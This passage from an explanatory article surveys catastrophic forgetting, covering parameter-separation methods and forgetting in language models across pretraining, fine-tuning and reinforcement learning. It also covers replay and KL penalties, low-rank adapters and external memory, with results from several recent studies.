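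The drawback is that the network grows with each new task. The number of units rises in proportion to the number of tasks, while the number of weights rises roughly with the square of the number of tasks, because each new column has connections from all the earlier ones. If one layer of a single column has 10,000 weights, the same layer needs 550,000 weights for ten columns and 2.1 million for twenty. In the paper's experiments, networks with more columns relied on a smaller proportion of the old features, so removing unneeded connections might limit this growth.

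Masks divide a fixed-size network among tasks by specifying which weights or units each task may use. After each task, PackNet, a method by Arun Mallya and Svetlana Lazebnik, removes the less useful weights, freezes the rest and makes the removed weights available to the next task. If every task keeps half of the weights that are still free, less than 1% remain free after seven tasks. Context-dependent gating activates mostly non-overlapping sets of units for different tasks.

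Masks are like projection, except that they protect individual weights instead of arbitrary directions. In the original two-weight example, freezing $w_1$ still lets the network reach $(1,-1)$ by changing $w_2$, as OGD does. In the reversed example, the old answer depends on both weights. A mask would have to freeze both to protect it, so the network could learn nothing new, whereas OGD could still change them together.

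A third approach adds an expert, a branch of the network that specialises in one task. *Overcoming Growth-Induced Forgetting in Task-Agnostic Continual Learning* (2024) describes a design that freezes the existing experts and connects their intermediate layers to those of the new one. The design is similar to a progressive network and, like one, grows with the number of tasks.

None of these designs forgets an old task as long as nothing changes the weights that task uses. For the same reason, learning a new task can't improve performance on an old one. Separation can also prevent tasks from sharing what they have in common. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato tested this on their 20 rotated MNIST tasks by dividing a network's hidden units equally among 20 networks, which left each with only five units per layer. These networks forgot nothing but averaged only 67% accuracy after five passes through the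 data. A single shared network reached 89% on shuffled data, and so did one trained on the tasks in order with GEM. Progressive networks avoid some of this problem because new columns can use old features, but old columns can't use new ones.

Separating parameters by task also requires choosing which part of the network to use at test time. *Continual Learning* (2020) notes that a progressive network can pick the right output only if the task is known. Hess and colleagues describe ways to infer the task, such as checking which task's data an input most resembles, but say that this can be difficult. Identifying the task is also usually the main difficulty in class-incremental learning.

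## Forgetting in large language models

A large language model goes through several stages of training on very different data. In pretraining, it learns to predict the next token in a huge, varied collection of text. In supervised fine-tuning, it trains on example answers that people or other models wrote. In reinforcement learning, it generates its own answers, and training makes the ones that earn a higher reward more likely. Some developers also continue pretraining on text from a single field, such as law.

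Language models are a hard test for the objective-mismatch account because the later training stages largely omit the loss on the pretraining data, yet models usually keep most of what they knew. Someone who knew only the results on Split MNIST might expect a model to lose most of its general knowledge after training on a few thousand conversations.

### Scale and pretraining

Andrew Lampinen argues in *What are the real problems of continual learning?* that these training pipelines would not work if each stage badly damaged what the model learned in the previous one. He thinks scale is a large part of why they work. Older research mostly used small networks, sometimes with only a few layers. Wider networks forget less on sequences of image tasks, partly because their gradients for different tasks are sparser and closer to orthogonal. Pretrained networks also forget less than networks that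 start from random weights, and this advantage grows with network size.

The success of the pipelines doesn't show how much scale contributed. As Lampinen notes, developers also make the change between stages more gradual, for example by "mid-training" on data that bridge two stages, and they often penalise divergence from the earlier model. They presumably also discard versions that have forgotten too much.

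Lampinen is a co-author of a more direct test. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, begin with a simple network that has room for $N$ features and trains on a mixture of tasks. Task $k$ makes up a share $\pi_k$ of the data, and learning its $j$th feature lowers the loss on that task by $\lambda_{k,j}$. The network reaches the lowest total loss by keeping the $N$ features with the highest utility,

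$$u_{k,j} = \pi_k\,\lambda_{k,j}.$$

Suppose a common task makes up 95% of the data and a rare one 5%, and the features of each are worth 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on. The common task's first five features have utilities of 0.95, 0.24, 0.11, 0.059 and 0.038, while the rare task's best feature has a utility of 0.05. A network with room for four features therefore learns only the common task, and one with room for five also learns the rare task's best feature.

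Network size also affects how much of the rare task is forgotten between its appearances. Once a wide network has learned the common task well, the gradient for that task is small, so it barely changes the features for the rare task. A narrow network still has a high loss on the common task, and training soon reuses the weights that had begun to encode the rare task. Huang and colleagues tested this by withholding the rare task for long periods, such as 1,280 steps, and then supplying all the missed examples at once. Narrow networks lost nearly everything they had learned about the rare task during each gap, while wide networks built on what they had kept.

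They then pretrained language models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters on ordinary text and inserted two artificial tasks at controlled rates. When the tasks were rare, only the larger models learned them. Bunching the examples together raised the loss even though the total number stayed the same. In the weights most involved in one of the tasks, the average cosine between the gradient from ordinary text and the gradient for the task was 0.10 in a 20-million-parameter model and almost exactly zero in a billion-parameter model.

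All these results come from pretraining, where the rare examples kept recurring. They show that larger models retain new learning for longer, but not that the models would retain it after the examples stopped for good.

Earlier experiments on width gave mixed results. Extra size made little difference to forgetting in Ramasesh and colleagues' experiments, and little difference beyond a certain point in Taheri and colleagues'. Davari and colleagues' wider network kept more useful features but did not end up much more accurate. *Teaching AI to learn*, an article from the AI news site Transformer, mentions some evidence that larger language models may forget more. Part of the disagreement could come from how forgetting is measured, since a larger model usually starts with better scores, which then have further to fall.

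### Losses in fine-tuning and continued pretraining

Language models can still forget a great deal when they train on a sequence of narrow tasks. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *FOREVER*, fine-tuned a model with 0.6 billion parameters on three such sequences. Each cell gives the average final score, followed in brackets by the average change on earlier tasks since the model had just learned them:

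| Sequence | Plain fine-tuning | EWC | Mixed replay | *FOREVER* | Joint training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 classification tasks | 47.2 (−12.6) | 51.0 (−10.3) | 65.8 (−8.0) | 72.9 (−4.7) | 77.4 |
| 15 tasks, "Long Sequence" | 36.0 (−17.5) | 44.8 (−13.8) | 65.1 (−11.4) | 69.4 (−5.0) | 77.8 |
| 15 text-generation tasks | 8.2 (−27.4) | 32.9 (−18.6) | 34.6 (−14.1) | 42.1 (−2.9) | 48.2 |

On the text-generation tasks, plain fine-tuning averaged about 34 points just after each task, but the model had lost roughly three quarters of that by the end. The replay methods stored 2% of the old data. *FOREVER* replays old examples at growing intervals, as in a schedule for revising vocabulary, but measures time by how far the weights have moved.

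A single round of training on one field can be just as damaging. In *Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models*, Wang, Shang and colleagues (2026) continued pretraining two small models on a billion tokens of legal text, then tested them on MMLU, a general-knowledge exam with four options per question. The model with 0.6 billion parameters scored 22.5% on non-legal subjects and 24.4% on law, no better than guessing. When the researchers mixed in text that the original model had generated, these scores were 40.2% and 30.9%. Training on legal text alone can hardly have erased the model's knowledge of law, so the low law score suggests that the model had lost its ability to answer exam questions. That would be closer to spurious forgetting than to the loss of particular facts.

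Fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken safety training, as Xiangyu Qi and colleagues reported in 2023. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) describes models fine-tuned on school mathematics problems under a wide range of settings. Their safety and helpfulness scores fell as their answers diverged from those of the original models, and larger models lost less. The mathematics training rewarded neither safe nor unsafe answers, so this looks like ordinary forgetting.

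### Self-generated replay and spare capacity

The standard remedy is to mix some pretraining data into the new data. In 2025, Louis Bethune and colleagues derived scaling laws for forgetting with this mixing. A scaling law is a formula that predicts a model's loss from quantities such as its size and the amount of data. Suhas Kotha and Percy Liang found in 2026 that mixing in pretraining data can also help a model learn the new task from fewer examples. But most developers of open models don't publish their pretraining data, so people who fine-tune those models can't mix in the original data.

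A language model can generate a substitute, because it has learned to produce text that resembles its training data. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, use this text to penalise changes in the model's predictions. They measure the change with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_x p(x)\log\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$, which is zero if two distributions agree and grows as they differ. If $p_0$ is the original model and $p_\theta$ the model in training, then

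$$\mathrm{KL}(p_0\,\|\,p_\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_0}[\log p_0(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_0}[\log p_\theta(x)].$$

The first term doesn't depend on the new weights, and the second is the ordinary loss on text generated by the original model. So ordinary training on self-generated text has the same average gradient as the penalty. The penalty gives a less noisy gradient because it compares the two models' full predictions for each token instead of using one sampled token as the right answer.

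In a small demonstration, a model with 2 million parameters learned four tasks on three-digit numbers, one after another: adding, reversing the digits, sorting them and adding modulo 1,000. Plain training destroyed its accuracy on each earlier task, while self-generated replay prevented the loss entirely. Marek and colleagues next pretrained a 205-million-parameter model on 30 billion tokens of general text and fine-tuned it on 10 million tokens of text about mathematics. The KL penalty led to the least forgetting, whether the old text was real or self-generated.

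They also fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a model already trained on conversations, to write Verilog, a language for designing computer chips. Given only the start-of-text marker, this model writes passages that look like pretraining data, such as the start of a medical abstract or a piece of code. A KL penalty on these passages almost eliminated the drop in its general-knowledge scores. The same penalty on another model's pretraining data worked equally well, but ordinary next-token training on those data caused more forgetting than no replay. The penalty only trains the model to keep its old predictions on that text, whereas next-token training also teaches it to imitate text from an unfamiliar source.

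Replay can't help much if the model has no room for new information. A modern language model can store an estimated 2 to 4 bits per parameter, so one with 6 million parameters can store about 1.5 to 3 megabytes. Marek and colleagues pretrained a model of this size on 100 billion tokens, or about 17,000 per parameter. The most efficient use of computing power is usually about 20 tokens per parameter. When they then fine-tuned the model on Spanish, any improvement in Spanish made its English worse, even with the penalty. The same kind of model pretrained on only 20 tokens per parameter could improve its Spanish without losing English.

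More pretraining gives a model more general features, but for a fixed size it also uses up spare capacity, which limits how well pretraining protects against forgetting. Among models with the same pretraining loss, the larger ones forgot less, though replay made more difference than size did.

Lowering the learning rate in fine-tuning reduced forgetting, but training then took proportionally more steps to reach a given loss on the new data. Below a certain point, lowering the rate further only made training slower. Replay allowed fast training at a high rate with little forgetting.

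Most of these experiments used models with 46 million parameters or fewer, and each generally added only one new task. Only the Llama experiment used a model with a billion parameters. The results are good evidence that forgetting nearly disappears when the objective includes a decent estimate of the old loss and the model has enough capacity for both the old and new tasks, but they don't establish how well the method works over many rounds of training.

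### A theory of factual knowledge

Wang and colleagues explain the benefit of replay with a simplified one-layer transformer that learns facts such as a person's university or employer. Each token in a sentence has a score for every possible answer. Training moves these scores towards values that reflect how often the token and the answer occur together in the current data. If the current data are all new, the scores end up reflecting the new data alone, wherever they started. If new examples make up a share $\alpha$ of the data and replayed ones the rest, the frequencies become

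$$\Pr = (1-\alpha)\,\Pr\nolimits_{\text{old}} + \alpha\,\Pr\nolimits_{\text{new}}.$$

Suppose people with the surname Ward all studied physics in the old data and law in the new. A model trained on the new data alone associates the surname only with law. With 20% replay, it associates the surname with physics 20% of the time, and the first name can help it identify which Ward the question is about.

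Weight penalties do worse in this theory. They slow the change in the scores, but they can preserve the old scores only if every score for a token counts as important. A few unprotected scores are enough to change the answer. Wang and colleagues conclude that penalties change the speed of forgetting but not the final result, and in their experiments EWC did slow the early loss of old facts without improving final recall. This conclusion isn't true of penalties in general, because in the two-weight example EWC moves the end of training from $(0.5,-0.5)$ to $(1,-1)$. It applies when the penalty misses many of the weights that the old answers depend on, which seems likely when a model stores very many facts.

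The researchers tested replay on biographies of 120,000 invented people, with five facts about each. A model with 160 million parameters learned 100,000 of the people in pretraining and the other 20,000 afterwards. During the second stage, half of the training text was replay that the model had generated itself, prompted in one of three ways. At the end, the model gave the right first token for 19.0% of the old facts when the replay had been prompted with random snippets of the new text, 21.0% with an older method called LAMOL, and 55.9% with the snippets to which the model paid most attention. Its score on the new facts was about 94% in every case. When only a tenth of the text was replay, the best of the three figures fell to 22.0%.

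These results look much worse than those of Marek and colleagues, who nearly eliminated forgetting, but the tests differ. Marek and colleagues measured average loss and general-knowledge scores, which replaying a varied sample of text can protect. Recalling 100,000 unrelated facts is a more demanding test, because a fact that never appears in the replay gets little protection. Wang and colleagues saw a sign of this when they found that replaying one stored biography of every person prevented more forgetting than replaying two biographies of half the people.

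### Reinforcement learning on the model's own answers

Reinforcement learning often causes much less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning. Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, trained models on one task at a time and measured the average drop on other tasks, including mathematics and two tests of safety. For supervised fine-tuning, they used correct answers from a larger model. For reinforcement learning, they used GRPO, an algorithm in which the model answers each question several times and training favours the answers that earn more than the others. All figures are in percentage points:

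| Model and new task | Supervised: gain | Supervised: drop elsewhere | GRPO: gain | GRPO: drop elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, following instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, general knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, arithmetic puzzles | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, following instructions | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, general knowledge | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
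| Qwen 2.5 7B, arithmetic puzzles | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

A lower learning rate reduced forgetting in supervised fine-tuning, but the models then failed to reach the same performance on the new task.

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, found the same difference with a 3-billion-parameter language model on mathematics, chemistry and tool use, and with a robot-control model. They trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best results from each method. As the models improved on the new task, their scores on old tasks barely changed with reinforcement learning but fell with supervised fine-tuning.

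Both teams trace the advantage to on-policy data, meaning answers that the current model generates during training. Reinforcement learning also differs from supervised fine-tuning by pushing the model away from wrong answers, so Shenfeld and colleagues tested the two differences separately. On the chemistry task, an algorithm that trained only on the model's own correct answers behaved like GRPO, while one that trained on other models' right and wrong answers behaved like supervised fine-tuning. Chen and colleagues found that a simpler reinforcement learning algorithm, REINFORCE, learned less than GRPO but also forgot little. They also reduced forgetting in supervised fine-tuning by having the model generate a fresh set of correct answers at the start of each pass.

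A question usually has many acceptable answers, and on-policy training tends towards the ones the model already favours. Shenfeld and colleagues show this with a version of MNIST in which the network only has to name a digit with the right parity, so that any even digit is correct for a picture of a four. Suppose the original network gives a picture a 30% chance of being a 4, 9% of being an 8, 1% of being a 0 and 60% of being odd. Keeping only the correct answers and rescaling gives 75%, 22.5% and 2.5%. If $q$ is any distribution over correct answers, $p$ is the original distribution and $p_c$ is this rescaled version, then

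$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) = \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p_c) + \log\frac{1}{p(\text{correct})}.$$

The last term is fixed, so the divergence is smallest when $q=p_c$, where it equals $\log(1/0.4)\approx0.92$ in this example. Supervised labels that were always "0" would be equally correct but have a divergence of $\log 100\approx4.6$. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under some conditions, reinforcement learning reaches the correct solution closest to the original model, as measured by this divergence.

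In the parity experiment, the divergence on the new task predicted forgetting on pictures of clothes with an $R^2$ of 0.96, where 1 is a perfect fit. Measures of how far the weights had moved were much less accurate predictors, with an $R^2$ of 0.34 to 0.58. Supervised training on labels chosen to minimise the divergence caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. For the language models, the $R^2$ was 0.71. The best predictor was $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$, but the proof concerns $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$, which predicted forgetting slightly less well.

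Chen and colleagues report that the link between divergence and forgetting didn't always hold in their experiments. It held especially poorly when they fine-tuned models on correct answers that the original model had generated. Those answers are a sample from the distribution that minimises the divergence in the formula above, but the models still forgot much more than with GRPO. Training repeatedly on a fixed sample may fit the model to those particular answers and so move it away from the distribution they came from. Generating fresh answers during training would prevent this.

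Their explanation uses bell curves in place of a language model. If the model is a single curve, supervised training on a new target forgets slightly less than reinforcement learning, losing 0.64 of the overlap with the old target compared with 0.70. If the model has one curve for old knowledge and another for the new task, supervised training draws probability away from the old curve and loses 0.12 of the overlap, whereas reinforcement learning mostly shifts the new curve. This shows that reinforcement learning's advantage depends on the model already having separate ways to do the two tasks, but it doesn't establish that language models are built like this.

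Later work has qualified the claim that reinforcement learning resists forgetting. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, suspected that earlier tests used tasks that were too familiar. They trained a model with 4 billion parameters on five recent tasks that combine images and text, from medical questions to navigation:

| Method | Average just after each task | Average at the end |
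|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 62.8% | 40.3% |
| GRPO | 59.3% | 48.5% |
| GRPO with a KL penalty | 58.7% | 52.2% |
| GSPO, a newer algorithm | 70.1% | 55.9% |
| CPO, Luo and colleagues' method | 69.7% | 67.3% |

Reinforcement learning caused clear forgetting here, though about half as much as supervised fine-tuning did. Unfamiliar tasks require larger changes to the model because there are more errors to correct. Reinforcement learning can also make a model worse at parts of the task it is being trained on. *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (2026) tracks individual problems that models learn to solve and then forget during training, and finds that replaying successful attempts preserves more of the solutions.

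### Does the objective-mismatch account predict this?

Neither plain supervised fine-tuning nor reinforcement learning without a penalty has a term for the old loss. The first four premises of the account therefore apply equally to both, and can't alone explain why one would forget less. The difference has to come from how much the updates for new data raise the old loss, which is the subject of the fifth premise.

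The two-weight example shows how this can happen. The task requires only that $w_1+w_2=0$, and training on it from $(1,0)$ leaves an old loss of 0.125. Suppose the supervised labels also require that $w_1=0$. Training then ends at $(0,0)$, with an old loss of 0.5. Similarly, a network trained on another model's answers has to change to match their wording, length and style as well as the right result. A reward for correctness doesn't depend on these details. In GRPO, the updates stop once all the answers to a question earn the same reward.

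Some comparisons make the result look more surprising than it is, because the reinforcement learning objective does contain something like the old loss. With a KL penalty of strength $\beta$ and a reward $r$, the best possible model gives answer $y$ a probability proportional to

$$p_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta},$$

so it keeps the original model's preferences among equally good answers. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) analyses a reinforcement learning target that explicitly includes the old behaviour, and compares it with supervised training on new data alone. In the supervised case, the ideal solution drops the old behaviour completely. If a share $\lambda$ of the training examples are old, it keeps exactly that share. As *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) points out about a similar comparison, the outcome depends on the target distributions as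 well as on the objectives.

Shenfeld and colleagues trained without this penalty, and Chen and colleagues found that removing it made little difference except for Llama models on instruction following. The account would explain the whole advantage of reinforcement learning if that advantage came from the penalty, but these results suggest that it mostly does not. The account is compatible with the results, but explaining them also requires a theory of which solution training reaches, as does explaining the effect of different optimizers.

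### Divergence penalties and low-rank adapters

A KL penalty works very well in Marek and colleagues' experiments but does little in most of Chen and colleagues', probably because they apply it to different inputs. Marek and colleagues compare the trained model with the original on old or self-generated text, while the usual penalty in reinforcement learning compares them on questions from the new task. Luo and colleagues call this an "objective mismatch". The usual penalty keeps the model's answers to new questions close to the original model's, which may slow learning without protecting answers to old questions unless the two kinds of question are similar. Learning without forgetting, the distillation method that also compares the models on new inputs, has the same weakness.

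Luo and colleagues prove a bound that shows which divergence matters. If $D$ is the average KL divergence per token on old questions, measured along the old model's own answers, the fall in expected reward on the old task is at most

$$B\sqrt{\frac{H\,D}{2}},$$

where $H$ is the maximum length of an answer in tokens and $B$ is the range of the reward. With rewards between 0 and 1 and answers of up to 100 tokens, a divergence of 0.0002 per token guarantees a fall of no more than 0.1. At 0.02 per token, the bound is 1 and guarantees nothing.

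Their method, CPO, approximates this divergence without old data. It protects the weights that changed most during earlier tasks, because these probably matter most to the old answers. Final accuracy was 67.3% with these weights protected and 56.2% with the same number of randomly chosen weights protected, so the choice of weights matters. CPO resembles EWC, and its success suggests that Wang and colleagues' doubts about weight penalties don't apply in every setting.

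Low-rank adapters, or LoRA, reduce the number of weights that training can change. The original weight matrix $W$ stays fixed and the layer uses $W+BA$, where $B$ and $A$ are thin matrices. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 weights and a rank of 16, training changes 131,072 weights instead of 16.8 million. Removing the adapter restores the original model exactly. But while the adapter is attached, it alters the model's answers to every input, so the combined model can still forget.

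Limiting the number of trainable weights, as adapters do, doesn't by itself stop training from changing a model's old answers. In the experiments of Marek and colleagues, a model trained with an adapter learned less about mathematics than one with full fine-tuning and forgot more of its general knowledge. When Wang and colleagues trained on an equal mix of new text and replay about their invented people, full training recalled 55.9% of the old facts and 93.7% of the new ones, while a rank-128 adapter recalled 51.4% and 88.2%. Freezing the first six layers did better than either, at 59.1% and 93.9%. All of the methods that Feng and colleagues compared also trained adapters, and the one without any other protection lost three quarters of what it had learned on the text-generation tasks. Other experiments, including some with the Muon optimizer, have found that adapters reduce forgetting, so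 their effect probably depends on the task and on how hard one trains them.

### Fixed weights and external memory

Developers can avoid forgetting in a model's weights by not changing them after release. They can instead put new information in the model's context (the text it reads before answering) or in a database it can search. As Transformer explains, a chatbot that seems to remember a user is typically looking up stored notes. Some models can read one or two million tokens at a time, and retrieval systems can search far larger collections. Adding a document to a database doesn't change how the model answers unrelated questions, and deleting the document removes its influence.

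The researcher Nathan Lambert argues that continued scaling of systems that use this approach will produce something indistinguishable from human learning, without the need to solve continual learning as a separate problem. Models also learn some kinds of pattern more flexibly from examples in their context than from training on the same examples.

Dorovatas, Schwerin and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Memory is the Key to Continual Learning Agents*, argue that context and external memory are not enough on their own. Long contexts take a lot of computation to process, and performance declines as they grow. A store that keeps everything grows without limit, and compressing it risks discarding something important. If the store is itself a neural network that keeps learning, as in some recent designs, forgetting occurs in that network instead. A model with fixed weights also can't adapt to fundamental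 changes in its users' needs or in the data it receives.

Lampinen raises a related concern about skills, which is that notes and documents help only when the model retrieves them. No general method yet turns what a model learns in one context into lasting improvement elsewhere. A mathematician who has learned hundreds of concepts picks up the next one faster, but a model with a folder of notes has to reread them each time.

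Dorovatas and colleagues propose to use both kinds of learning. A long-term memory would store new experiences immediately, and the model would retrieve them as needed. At longer intervals, the model would train on the stored experiences, so that useful patterns entered its weights and the memory could drop some details. They hope that infrequent, careful updates would cause less forgetting than constant ones. Each update would still train the model on a small and unrepresentative part of what it knows, so it would need to replay older material or find some other way to keep its loss on older material from rising.
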